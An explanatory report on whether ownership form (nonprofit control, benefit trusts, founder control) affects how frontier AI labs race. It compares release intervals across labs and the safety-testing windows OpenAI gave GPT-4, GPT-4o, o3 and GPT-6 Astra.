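# Measuring racing behavior across AI labs with different ownership forms

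## Who owns the AI labs, and what counts as racing

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. As of December 2026, frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on the American side, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France. These labs build similar products in similar ways, but they are owned and controlled very differently. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Trustees without a financial stake choose most of Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund manager's side project.

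The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that commercial pressure would lead a lab to cut corners on safety, and they chose unusual corporate structures partly to resist it. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, described the trade-off to TIME in May 2024. A lab earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but the longer its researchers test a finished model, the surer they can be that releasing it is safe. Israel called these two aims "at least theoretically in tension". If owners affect how a lab makes this trade-off, labs with different owners should behave differently, and some of the difference should be visible from outside.

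### Three questions about ownership

A lab's ownership form consists of its legal form, who controls its board, and who has a claim on its profits. Considering these separately helps because a lab can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in another.

Most labs are ordinary for-profit companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are also for-profit but have a public purpose written into their charters. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter, which was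 far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. The directors' duty to shareholders made it hard for them to refuse, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas a PBC's directors could have considered other factors.

That difference is real but probably small for a lab deciding when to release a model. Israel told TIME that PBC status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglects the purpose. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, goes further in an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. Directors of an ordinary company can already justify spending on safety as good for long-term value, and American courts rarely second-guess such business decisions. On this view, the PBC form mostly protects directors from lawsuits they would have won anyway.

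Control of the board matters more, since the board can dismiss the chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's earlier plans to restructure. One weakness is that the two boards overlap, so most of the people who supervise the company's board also sit on it. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A second director was to leave the company's board within a year.

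Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who elect a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that this majority is four of seven. Shareholders elect the other three, and a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote. Existing trustees choose new ones. The Trust may not have final control, because the directors it elects still owe duties to stockholders, as Israel pointed out in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

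Founders control most of the other labs. xAI, once a benefit corporation, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, whose holders elect most of the board. Musk controls that class. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) places the Anthropic founders' special share in the same tradition.

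DeepSeek's ownership has changed the most. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*), and it took no outside investment until 2026. Liang personally supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the first round, according to sources cited by Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. For the second round, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, traced 31 investors through Chinese company records. The largest are Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and state capital reportedly makes up 27% of the round. The investors hold their stakes through a partnership, and Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages it. DeepSeek can therefore still be described as founder-controlled, but no longer as hedge-fund-owned.

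| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who has a claim on the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff, former staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, with a founder majority | Holders of ordinary and non-voting shares, including Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%) |
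| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a listed for-profit company | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Listed for-profit company | Meta's shareholders; founder Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes | Meta's shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk controls the vote | SpaceX's shareholders |
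| DeepSeek | Chinese for-profit company | Liang Wenfeng keeps control | Liang and, since 2026, outside investors, some of them state-backed |
| Z.ai | Chinese for-profit company, listed in Hong Kong | Its shareholders | Its shareholders |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba Group, a listed for-profit company | Alibaba's shareholders; a partnership of senior managers has long had the right to nominate most directors | Alibaba's shareholders |
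| Mistral | Private French for-profit company | Its founders and investors | Its founders, staff and investors |

Some cells in the table are more certain than others. OpenAI's percentages date from October 2025, and new investors have probably diluted them since. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a funding round from November 2026. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, records only that they are for-profit. The voting arrangements in those rows are long-standing, but the exact percentages change from year to year. Mistral's row is the least certain because a private company need not publish its shareholder agreements.

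The last column is more uniform than the labs' reputations would suggest, because no lab in the table still limits its investors' profits. OpenAI was the only one that used to, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that its caps are gone and that everyone now holds regular equity. OpenAI and Anthropic still differ from the other seven labs in their legal form and, above all, in who picks their directors. They are the only two mission-bound labs in the table, meaning that their charters and controlling bodies oblige them to weigh a public purpose.

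### Racing is different from speed

Racing means giving up safety margin (testing, time, staff or restraint) to reach a capability or release a model sooner, because of what rivals do. Every part of this definition is necessary. A lab can release a model every month without racing if it finishes every planned test each time. It is racing if it drops the last three weeks of testing because a competitor has announced a launch date, even if it releases only once a year. A lab that tests very little because its leaders think the dangers are imaginary may be worse than one that races, but that is a different problem, since it would test just as little if it had no competitors.

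Suppose a lab would give a new model ten weeks of safety testing if no rival were close, but gives it six because one is. The amount of racing is the four-week difference. Outsiders can sometimes observe how long the lab tested the model, but never how long it would have tested without a close rival, and often the lab's own managers could not confidently give that second figure. Every practical measure of racing therefore has to estimate the difference indirectly.

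### Five indicators and how to measure them

The release interval is the number of days between one major model release by a lab and its next. A researcher can measure it by listing public release dates, calculating the gaps between them, and taking the median for each year so that a single long gap does not dominate. The definition of "major" has to be the same for all labs, because a lab that gives every small update a new number will otherwise look faster than one that updates its models silently. One option is to count only models released with a new system card, the document in which a lab reports its safety tests and results. The release interval is the easiest indicator to collect but the weakest evidence of racing, because by itself it measures only speed. It is more informative when compared with rivals' release dates, since releases that repeatedly come within days of a competitor's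 launch suggest that the lab is watching that competitor.

The testing window, the number of days between safety testers receiving a model and its release, is closer to the definition. If testers get an early version that the lab keeps training for weeks, a long window overstates how well anyone examined the final model. Staff usually get access before outside evaluators, so the two groups' windows need separate columns. Automated tests can now cover in an afternoon what once took a team a week, so a shorter window is suspicious only if the amount of testing also fell.

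Reported compression of safety evaluations covers cases in which someone with direct knowledge says that a lab shortened, skipped or postponed a planned test. The source might be an employee, an outside tester, a court witness or the lab itself. For each case, one would record the plan, what happened and the reason people gave. This is the only one of the five indicators that can capture the "because of what rivals do" part of the definition, but it is also the most biased. Journalists cover some labs far more than others, and some labs' staff talk more. Publishing detailed testing plans also exposes a lab to reports that it broke them, which a lab without plans avoids. A lab with no reports may simply have received less scrutiny.

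Compute growth is the rate at which a lab's computing power increases. If a lab has capacity C₁ at one date and C₂ y years later, its yearly growth factor is (C₂/C₁)^(1/y), so a lab that goes from 1 unit to 9 in two years has tripled each year on average. Capacity can mean the number of operations used to train the largest model, the number of chips, or electrical power. When labs keep these figures secret, spending and signed contracts are a rough substitute. Compute growth shows how hard a lab is pushing for capability but not what the lab gave up, and much of the compute serves customers rather than training new models. Fast growth therefore counts as a sign of racing only when some measure of safety effort lags behind it.

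One such measure is the share of research and engineering staff who work on safety, which is more useful than raw headcount because headcount is misleading in a growing company. If a safety team grows from 50 to 100 people while the technical staff grows from 500 to 2,000, the team's share falls from 10% to 5%. Labs rarely publish the size of either group, so researchers have to estimate both from staff profiles, announcements and departures. They also have to decide who counts as safety staff, since someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests might be doing safety research, product work or both.

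### Three accounts of why ownership might matter

Why would an owner's identity change any of this? A small piece of algebra helps. Imagine the people who decide on a release weighing one more week of testing. The extra week lowers their chance of being first by a, and lowers the chance that the model does serious harm by b. Let W be what being first is worth to them, and L what serious harm would cost them. They will release now if

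a × W > b × L.

Suppose a week's delay lowers a lab's chance of being first by five percentage points and the risk of disaster by a tenth of a point. The deciders then release as soon as they value the prize, W, at more than a fiftieth of the loss, L. Rivals affect the decision through a, the reduction in the chance of being first from waiting a week. It is close to zero when no competitor is near, so testing continues, but it rises sharply when one is. Ownership can affect the decision only through W and L, the stakes as the deciders see them, and there are three main accounts of how.

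The profit account is the most familiar. Investors who keep the winnings have a large W, and they pass it on to the managers they appoint. W shrinks if the profit claim is removed or capped, or if control goes to people without one. This was part of OpenAI's reasoning in 2015, when it started as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and argued that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on a positive human impact. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release that day, including OpenAI's hope that AI would spread as widely "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site lacks that qualification.

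One good objection, from Weiss's ECGI article, is that large technology companies often invest in labs for strategic reasons, such as selling computing power, which a cap on dividends does not affect. A cap can even weaken support for expensive safety work. A profit-seeking owner supports such work mainly because it may protect the company's value in the long run, and an owner whose gains stop at a fixed level has less reason to care about the long run. Also, no lab caps profits any longer, so the account now depends entirely on control by directors who answer to a foundation or a trust and so supposedly feel less pressure to pursue profit.

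According to the capital account, ownership hardly matters because W is mostly about survival. Training frontier models costs so much that a lab that falls behind cannot raise the money for its next model and has to drop out of the race, whatever its charter contains. OpenAI's history fits this account well. Its 2015 announcement listed $1 billion in commitments, of which the founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" over the next few years. By 2019, according to Frazier, its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models, and they set up a for-profit arm to attract investors. By late 2026 the company was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion. DeepSeek relied on its founder's money for about three years before it also turned to investors. Liu puts its two funding rounds of 2026 at about 156.5 billion yuan in total.

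Capital can also override formal control. Weiss points out that whoever supplies a lab's money, talent or computing power has influence over it, regardless of who elects its board. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held equity, Altman was back and two of the three directors who had fired him were gone, TIME reported. This is only one episode, and the dispute was over trust in Altman, not a model's release date, but it suggests that the right to appoint directors does not settle who is in charge.

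On the mission account, contrary to the usual expectation, a lab's mission can give it a reason to race. People who think that advanced AI could go very badly, and that they would handle it better than their competitors, have a reason to win that has nothing to do with money. For them, W includes the harm they expect if someone else gets there first. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that it hoped to become one. The word "leading" matters because an institution that finishes fifth cannot do that job. Anthropic's strategy rests on a similar idea. Daniel Colson, who runs a research group called the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that the company's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier, in the belief that good safety research requires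 world-leading models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits in its 2026 filing to most forms of slowing down only if the whole industry does the same.

A mission can also lead a lab to stand aside. Frazier quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in 2019 that the "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's charter has what the Future of Life Institute calls an "assist clause", under which OpenAI would, late in the development of human-level AI, stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead. In the inequality, a sense of mission raises both L and W, and the theory doesn't determine which rises more. Labs that aren't bound to a mission can hold strong beliefs too. DeepSeek is an ordinary for-profit company, but according to Jiang, Liang reportedly told its investors that the company had no interest in anything except making models more intelligent.

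### What each account predicts

| Indicator | Profit account | Capital account | Mission account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release interval | Longer at mission-bound labs | Shortens at all labs together | As short at mission-bound labs as elsewhere, unless they hold back finished models |
| Testing window | Longer at mission-bound labs, even when rivals are close | Shrinks at all labs by similar amounts | Long at mission-bound labs while they lead; shrinks when a rival they distrust draws near |
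| Reported compression | Mostly at labs whose controllers stand to profit | At every kind of lab, clustered around rivals' launches and funding rounds | At mission-bound labs too, with the danger of a rival winning as the stated reason |
| Compute growth | Slower at mission-bound labs | Equally steep wherever a lab can raise the money | As fast at mission-bound labs as anywhere, or faster |
| Safety staffing | Larger share at mission-bound labs | Share falls everywhere as labs expand | Larger share at mission-bound labs, together with fast compute growth |

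No single row is enough to decide between the three accounts. A large safety team at Anthropic, for example, fits the profit account and the mission account equally well. Those two accounts make different predictions about compute, and about what happens to testing when a competitor is about to release. OpenAI lifted the limits on its investors' profits in its 2025 recapitalization, and only the profit account predicts that a lab will race harder after such a change.

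The accounts also differ in how easy they are to refute. The capital account is the easiest to refute, since a large and lasting gap between mission-bound labs and the rest would count heavily against it, unless a confounder such as market position explains the gap. The mission account is the hardest, because a mission can justify both hurrying and holding back, so its defenders could explain nearly any pattern after the fact. Evidence would support it only if mission-bound labs hurry specifically when a rival they distrust is close behind or already ahead, as the account predicts.

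## How often the labs have released models since 2023

If labs hurry because their owners seek profit, OpenAI and Anthropic should leave more time between releases than their competitors. ARK Investment Management, an American fund manager, computed the median number of days between major releases at five labs. ARK sells funds built around fast technological change, so it has some interest in showing that AI is speeding up.

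| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to April 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 170.5 | 84.5 | 58 | 49 |
| Anthropic | 126 | 168 | 75 | 71.5 |
| Google | 210 | 105 | 67.5 | 93 |
| xAI | 135 | 105 | 135.5 | 135.5 |
| Meta | 144 | 371 | 256 | 368 |

In 2026 the two mission-bound labs had the shortest intervals between releases, the opposite of what the profit account predicts. But OpenAI ranked fourth of five in 2023, Anthropic ranked fourth in 2024, and Google ranked between them in 2025. The capital account also fits the data poorly, since it predicts that intervals shorten at all labs together, and Meta's got longer.

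### What the medians consist of

Public release dates are enough to reconstruct much of ARK's table if each gap is assigned to the year in which it ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, GPT-5.4 on March 5 and GPT-5.5 on April 23. The gaps are 56, 28 and 49 days, and their median matches ARK's figure of 49. Anthropic's 71.5 is the midpoint of two gaps, 73 and 70 days, between Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Google's 93 matches one gap, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's four figures are also single gaps, the last of which runs from Llama 4 on April 5, 2025 to Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. These medians are based on so few gaps that moving one launch by a month would change them a lot.

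The reconstruction also shows some odd omissions in ARK's figures. Anthropic's apparent slowdown in 2024, from a median of 126 days between releases to 168, can be reproduced exactly only by leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. Including it lowers the 2024 median to 108 days, and Anthropic's intervals then shorten every year. Meta's 2024 figure of 371 days likewise leaves out the first Llama 3 models, and including them gives 185.5 days.

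The xAI row is the least trustworthy. xAI released its first model in November 2023, so no gap between two of its models can have ended that year. The identical 135.5 in 2025 and 2026 may be an old value that ARK carried over.

The labs' announcements extend the series for OpenAI and Anthropic to the end of November 2026. ARK's 2026 figures fit a rule that counts a release only when it is the lab's new top model for general use. By that rule, OpenAI's next releases were GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Anthropic's were Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.2 on November 9.

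| Lab | Gaps ending in 2026, in days | Median for 2026 | ARK's median for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 56 | 58 |
| Anthropic | 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 69.5 | 75 |

So by a consistent count, neither lab sped up much in 2026. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace. The investor Tunguz also found no upward trend in major labs' monthly model releases after November 2025.

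Meta moved in the opposite direction, with a median of 368 days between releases in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, had included Muse Spark 1.1 in its index by July 17, about three months after the first Muse Spark. Counting that release would cut Meta's median to roughly 230 days.

### How the definition of a release changes the ranking

Counting only top models is one of many ways to count releases. The next table gives counts under three rules for the same period, January 1 to April 28, 2026, and under a fourth rule for the period since the start of 2023.

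| What counts as a release | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New top models for general use | 49 | 71.5 |
| The same, plus one smaller model each (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 32 | 58 |
| The same again, plus Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use | 32 | 30.5 |
| Whole-number generations only, since 2023 (GPT-4, 5, 6; Claude 1 to 5) | 634.5 | 310 |

OpenAI is well ahead under the first two rules. Under the third, Anthropic leads by a day and a half. Under the fourth, Anthropic releases twice as often as OpenAI. Meta, the slowest lab in ARK's table, is level with Anthropic under this rule, at 313.5 days, if Muse Spark counts as a new generation after Llama 4. The fourth rule is poor because it excludes o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, only because of its name. But the other three are defensible, and which lab is fastest depends on which of them is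 used.

It is also not always clear when a release happened or how many releases to count. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, from the following week, describes the model as available in the company's workplace and coding products and to outside developers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch because the US government had barred foreigners from using it, and brought it back on July 1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day and are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they could count as one release or two.

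Counts of model releases use different definitions of a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) excludes point releases (minor numbered updates) so that labs get no credit for inflating version numbers. It counts 13 major releases for Anthropic from the start of 2023 to June 2026, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek. But its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are point releases by name. Anthropic had produced only five whole-number generations, so it could not have reached 13 without such models.

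Their figure for Meta over the last four quarters is zero, so they evidently did not count Muse Spark. Segreto (2026) did not count it either, writing in *The Release Clock* in July that Meta had gone fifteen months without a frontier language model. However, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index that month, the same as Z.ai's best model.

Segreto's count covers 67 flagship models from seven labs and uses the average gap between releases instead of the median. Anthropic's average fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. Anthropic's average could only be 29 days if the count includes models below the top of the company's range, which also explains why Segreto's count shows a strong acceleration in 2026 and a count of only top models doesn't.

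For all seven labs combined, the average gap between releases shrank from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. Segreto attributes much of that to more labs releasing models. Eight labs that each release a model every two months will together release about one a week, even if none of them has sped up.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has the widest count, with 223 releases by ten labs since June 2018. It lists 63 from OpenAI, 32 from Mistral, 27 from Anthropic, 26 from Google and 21 from DeepSeek. OpenAI's total is higher partly because the count starts years before most of the other labs existed. Software generated the report from public trackers and nobody reviewed it, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they put Mistral, an ordinary for-profit company, ahead of Anthropic.

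### Counting improvements instead of releases

One way around the naming problem is to count improvements in test scores instead of releases. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this to get a realistic figure for how often labs post better scores, for use in a simulation of the market for AI tests. For each lab and each benchmark (a standard test of AI ability), it finds every date on which the lab beat its own previous best, then calculates the average gap between consecutive dates in months. It leaves out four benchmarks on which new results appear almost continuously, and for three on which the leading labs had nearly reached the maximum score, it stops counting at the last record.

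| Lab | Median months between advances | Mean months between advances | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 17 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 8 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 9 |

Ranked by median, the labs are in nearly the same order as in ARK's 2026 column, but much closer together. Meta's median interval is less than twice OpenAI's, but more than seven times as long in ARK's table. Anthropic's median is less than five days shorter than xAI's. Ranking the labs by mean instead puts xAI first and OpenAI fourth, because OpenAI went a very long time between advances on some benchmarks. xAI's figures are based on only 23 advances, compared with 127 for OpenAI.

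This is probably the fairest of the comparisons, since a lab can't improve its position by renaming a model. But it pools 2023 to 2026, so it can't show whether any lab sped up, and it leaves out a lab on any benchmark where nobody tested that lab's models. Dave and colleagues think these missing tests partly explain Meta's long median.

### Keeping release frequency apart from progress

More frequent releases can also make AI progress look faster than it is. Suppose one lab improves by 12 points on some scale in a single launch each year, and another improves by 1 point with a launch every month. Both progress at the same speed, but on a chart with one dot per release, the second lab has twelve dots for each one from the first, so a curve fitted to all the dots will mostly follow the second lab.

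Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has a simple remedy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, takes only the models that set a new record and draws a straight line from each record to the next. If a model scores s₁ on day t₁ and the next record-holder scores s₂ on day t₂, the value on any day t between them is

s(t) = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

Every day then has exactly one value, so a month with many releases counts no more than a month with few. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to data prepared in this way and in three others, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of four measures, progress had sped up, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test with tight limits on attempts and tools,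 showed no acceleration. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

SwiftAlerts estimates that Anthropic's yearly number of releases roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. If progress per year also rose two- to threefold, the average improvement from one release to the next has stayed about the same size. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's trend describes the best models from all labs together. Still, it counts against the idea that the extra releases are mostly trivial updates.

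### Why the fastest labs may not be racing most

A short interval between releases is a sign of racing only if the lab gave up some safety margin to achieve it. Labs can release more often without reducing that margin in several ways, at least two of which apply to OpenAI and Anthropic in particular.

The simplest way to release more often is to release in smaller steps. Segreto thinks the last halving of the intervals came partly from labs no longer saving everything for an annual flagship, a change that a lab can make only once. A lab that releases small improvements can compare each model with a predecessor that millions of people have already used, and if something goes wrong, the new model is only slightly more dangerous than the old one. This is a reasonable argument for frequent releases, but it depends on the steps being small and on the lab testing each one properly. If staff treat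 every update as too minor for a full set of tests, many minor updates can add up to a major change that nobody examined as a whole.

The interval between releases can be badly misleading. In spring 2026, Anthropic's interval shrank while the company was holding back its strongest model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Over the next nine weeks, the company released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5, a version of the stronger technology for general use. Two of the shortest gaps in Anthropic's release series, 42 and 12 days, fall in this period.

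Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, head of product management for Anthropic's research, said the company had tested the model internally and with outside attackers, and was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Penn is not a neutral source, but the months of restricted access are publicly documented.

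AI-assisted research is another possible explanation, and a more troublesome one because it applies most to the two labs with unusual owners. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested in June 2026 that if AI can help to improve AI even slightly, the labs that benefit should release models faster and faster. He thought this was visible only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts checked and found that release rates were climbing at both labs but not at Meta or DeepSeek, and that Google's had jumped only recently.

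The proposed mechanism is that a company uses its finished model to build the next one faster, not that the model modifies itself. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers do the same with Codex.

Coding agents could distort comparisons of release intervals, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab needs 100 days to build a model and then 20 days to test it, so it releases every 120 days. If coding agents halve the building time, the lab can release every 70 days without cutting its testing. A second lab has the same original schedule but no coding agents, and it races by cutting testing from 20 days to 5, so it releases every 105 days. Ranking the two by release interval would wrongly identify the first lab as the one racing.

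SwiftAlerts concedes that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve. The flat intervals of 2026 also fit Mollick's theory poorly, since coding agents kept improving that year. The labs may, however, have used the time they saved to make each model better instead of releasing it sooner. Unless AI-assisted research can be ruled out as an explanation, it is a confounder, because Claude Code and Codex belong to the two mission-bound labs and any speed-up from these tools would look like an effect of ownership.

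Release dates offer some evidence that labs react to each other. Four of OpenAI's six top releases in 2026 came on the same day as one of Anthropic's or up to eight days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 a week after Opus 4.7, GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. If the dates were unrelated, we would expect about one such case. However, the eight-day limit was chosen after seeing the dates, which exaggerates the pattern, and a lab that times its launches to answer a rival may just be holding back a finished model until then.

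GPT-5.2 is a clearer case of a lab hurrying a release because of a competitor. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*, Sam Altman reportedly declared an internal "code red" in early December 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI paused projects outside its core business and reassigned teams to speed up development. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which was half its median interval between releases that year. But extra staff can finish a model early without skipping tests, so whether OpenAI also reduced its safety margin depends on how long its testers had.

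## OpenAI's safety testing time from GPT-4 to GPT-6

People who worked on OpenAI's safety testing have told journalists how much time they had to test three of its earlier models. For later models, including GPT-5.2, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own documents.

| Model | Release | Time for testing | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months | People familiar with the testing, speaking in 2025 |
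| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for the tests of catastrophic risks | Insiders; OpenAI confirmed it |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | People familiar with the testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | At least 16 days | Dates of OpenAI's announcements |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. GPT-4's six months probably overstate the time spent on testing, because OpenAI also used that time to make the model safer. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that, according to one person who knew the work, testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing. They might have missed them if they had only had a few weeks.

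### One week for GPT-4o

By spring 2024, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet it, despite complaints from employees. The company sent launch party invitations before the testing began. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

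A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the single week to the Post. He thought it was enough time, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that it was "not the best way to do it". The team had prepared with dry runs and by booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This counts in OpenAI's favor, since bad results would have changed which model it released without delaying the launch. But the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time to do so. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

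OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports a much longer period of testing for the same launch. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to a series of unfinished versions from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing after it. Both figures are accurate, but the one-week figure covers only the tests of the most serious risks. It is the better evidence of racing, because the launch date determined how long those tests lasted. The Post's sources did not say that a rival determined the launch date, although OpenAI did launch GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.

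### "Just days" for o3

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the tests were less thorough and staff had fewer resources. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes the eight as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. One person testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released the following week, called the rush "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

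Two of the complaints were about what OpenAI tested rather than how long it took. One was that testers often worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a former member of the technical staff as saying it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". The other was about OpenAI's commitment to fine-tune its models on dangerous topics, which means training a finished model further on specialized data, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of them. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o.

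OpenAI defended the shorter windows, saying that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It also said there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

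This case fits the definition of racing better than GPT-4o does, because the sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources were testers, though, and may not have known everything OpenAI's leaders considered when they set the date.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models

OpenAI's system cards for its recent models give more detail about what it tested than about how long the testing took, but the dates in its announcements set a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that by August 18, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI then ran more evaluations, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. Selected customers got the model two days later. Testers therefore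 had some version of Astra for at least 16 days before that release, and probably longer, because the August statement already relied on test results.

With a median of 56 days between releases in 2026, OpenAI would need to have about three top models in testing at any time if it still tested every model for six months. That is possible, but nothing in OpenAI's public documents suggests it.

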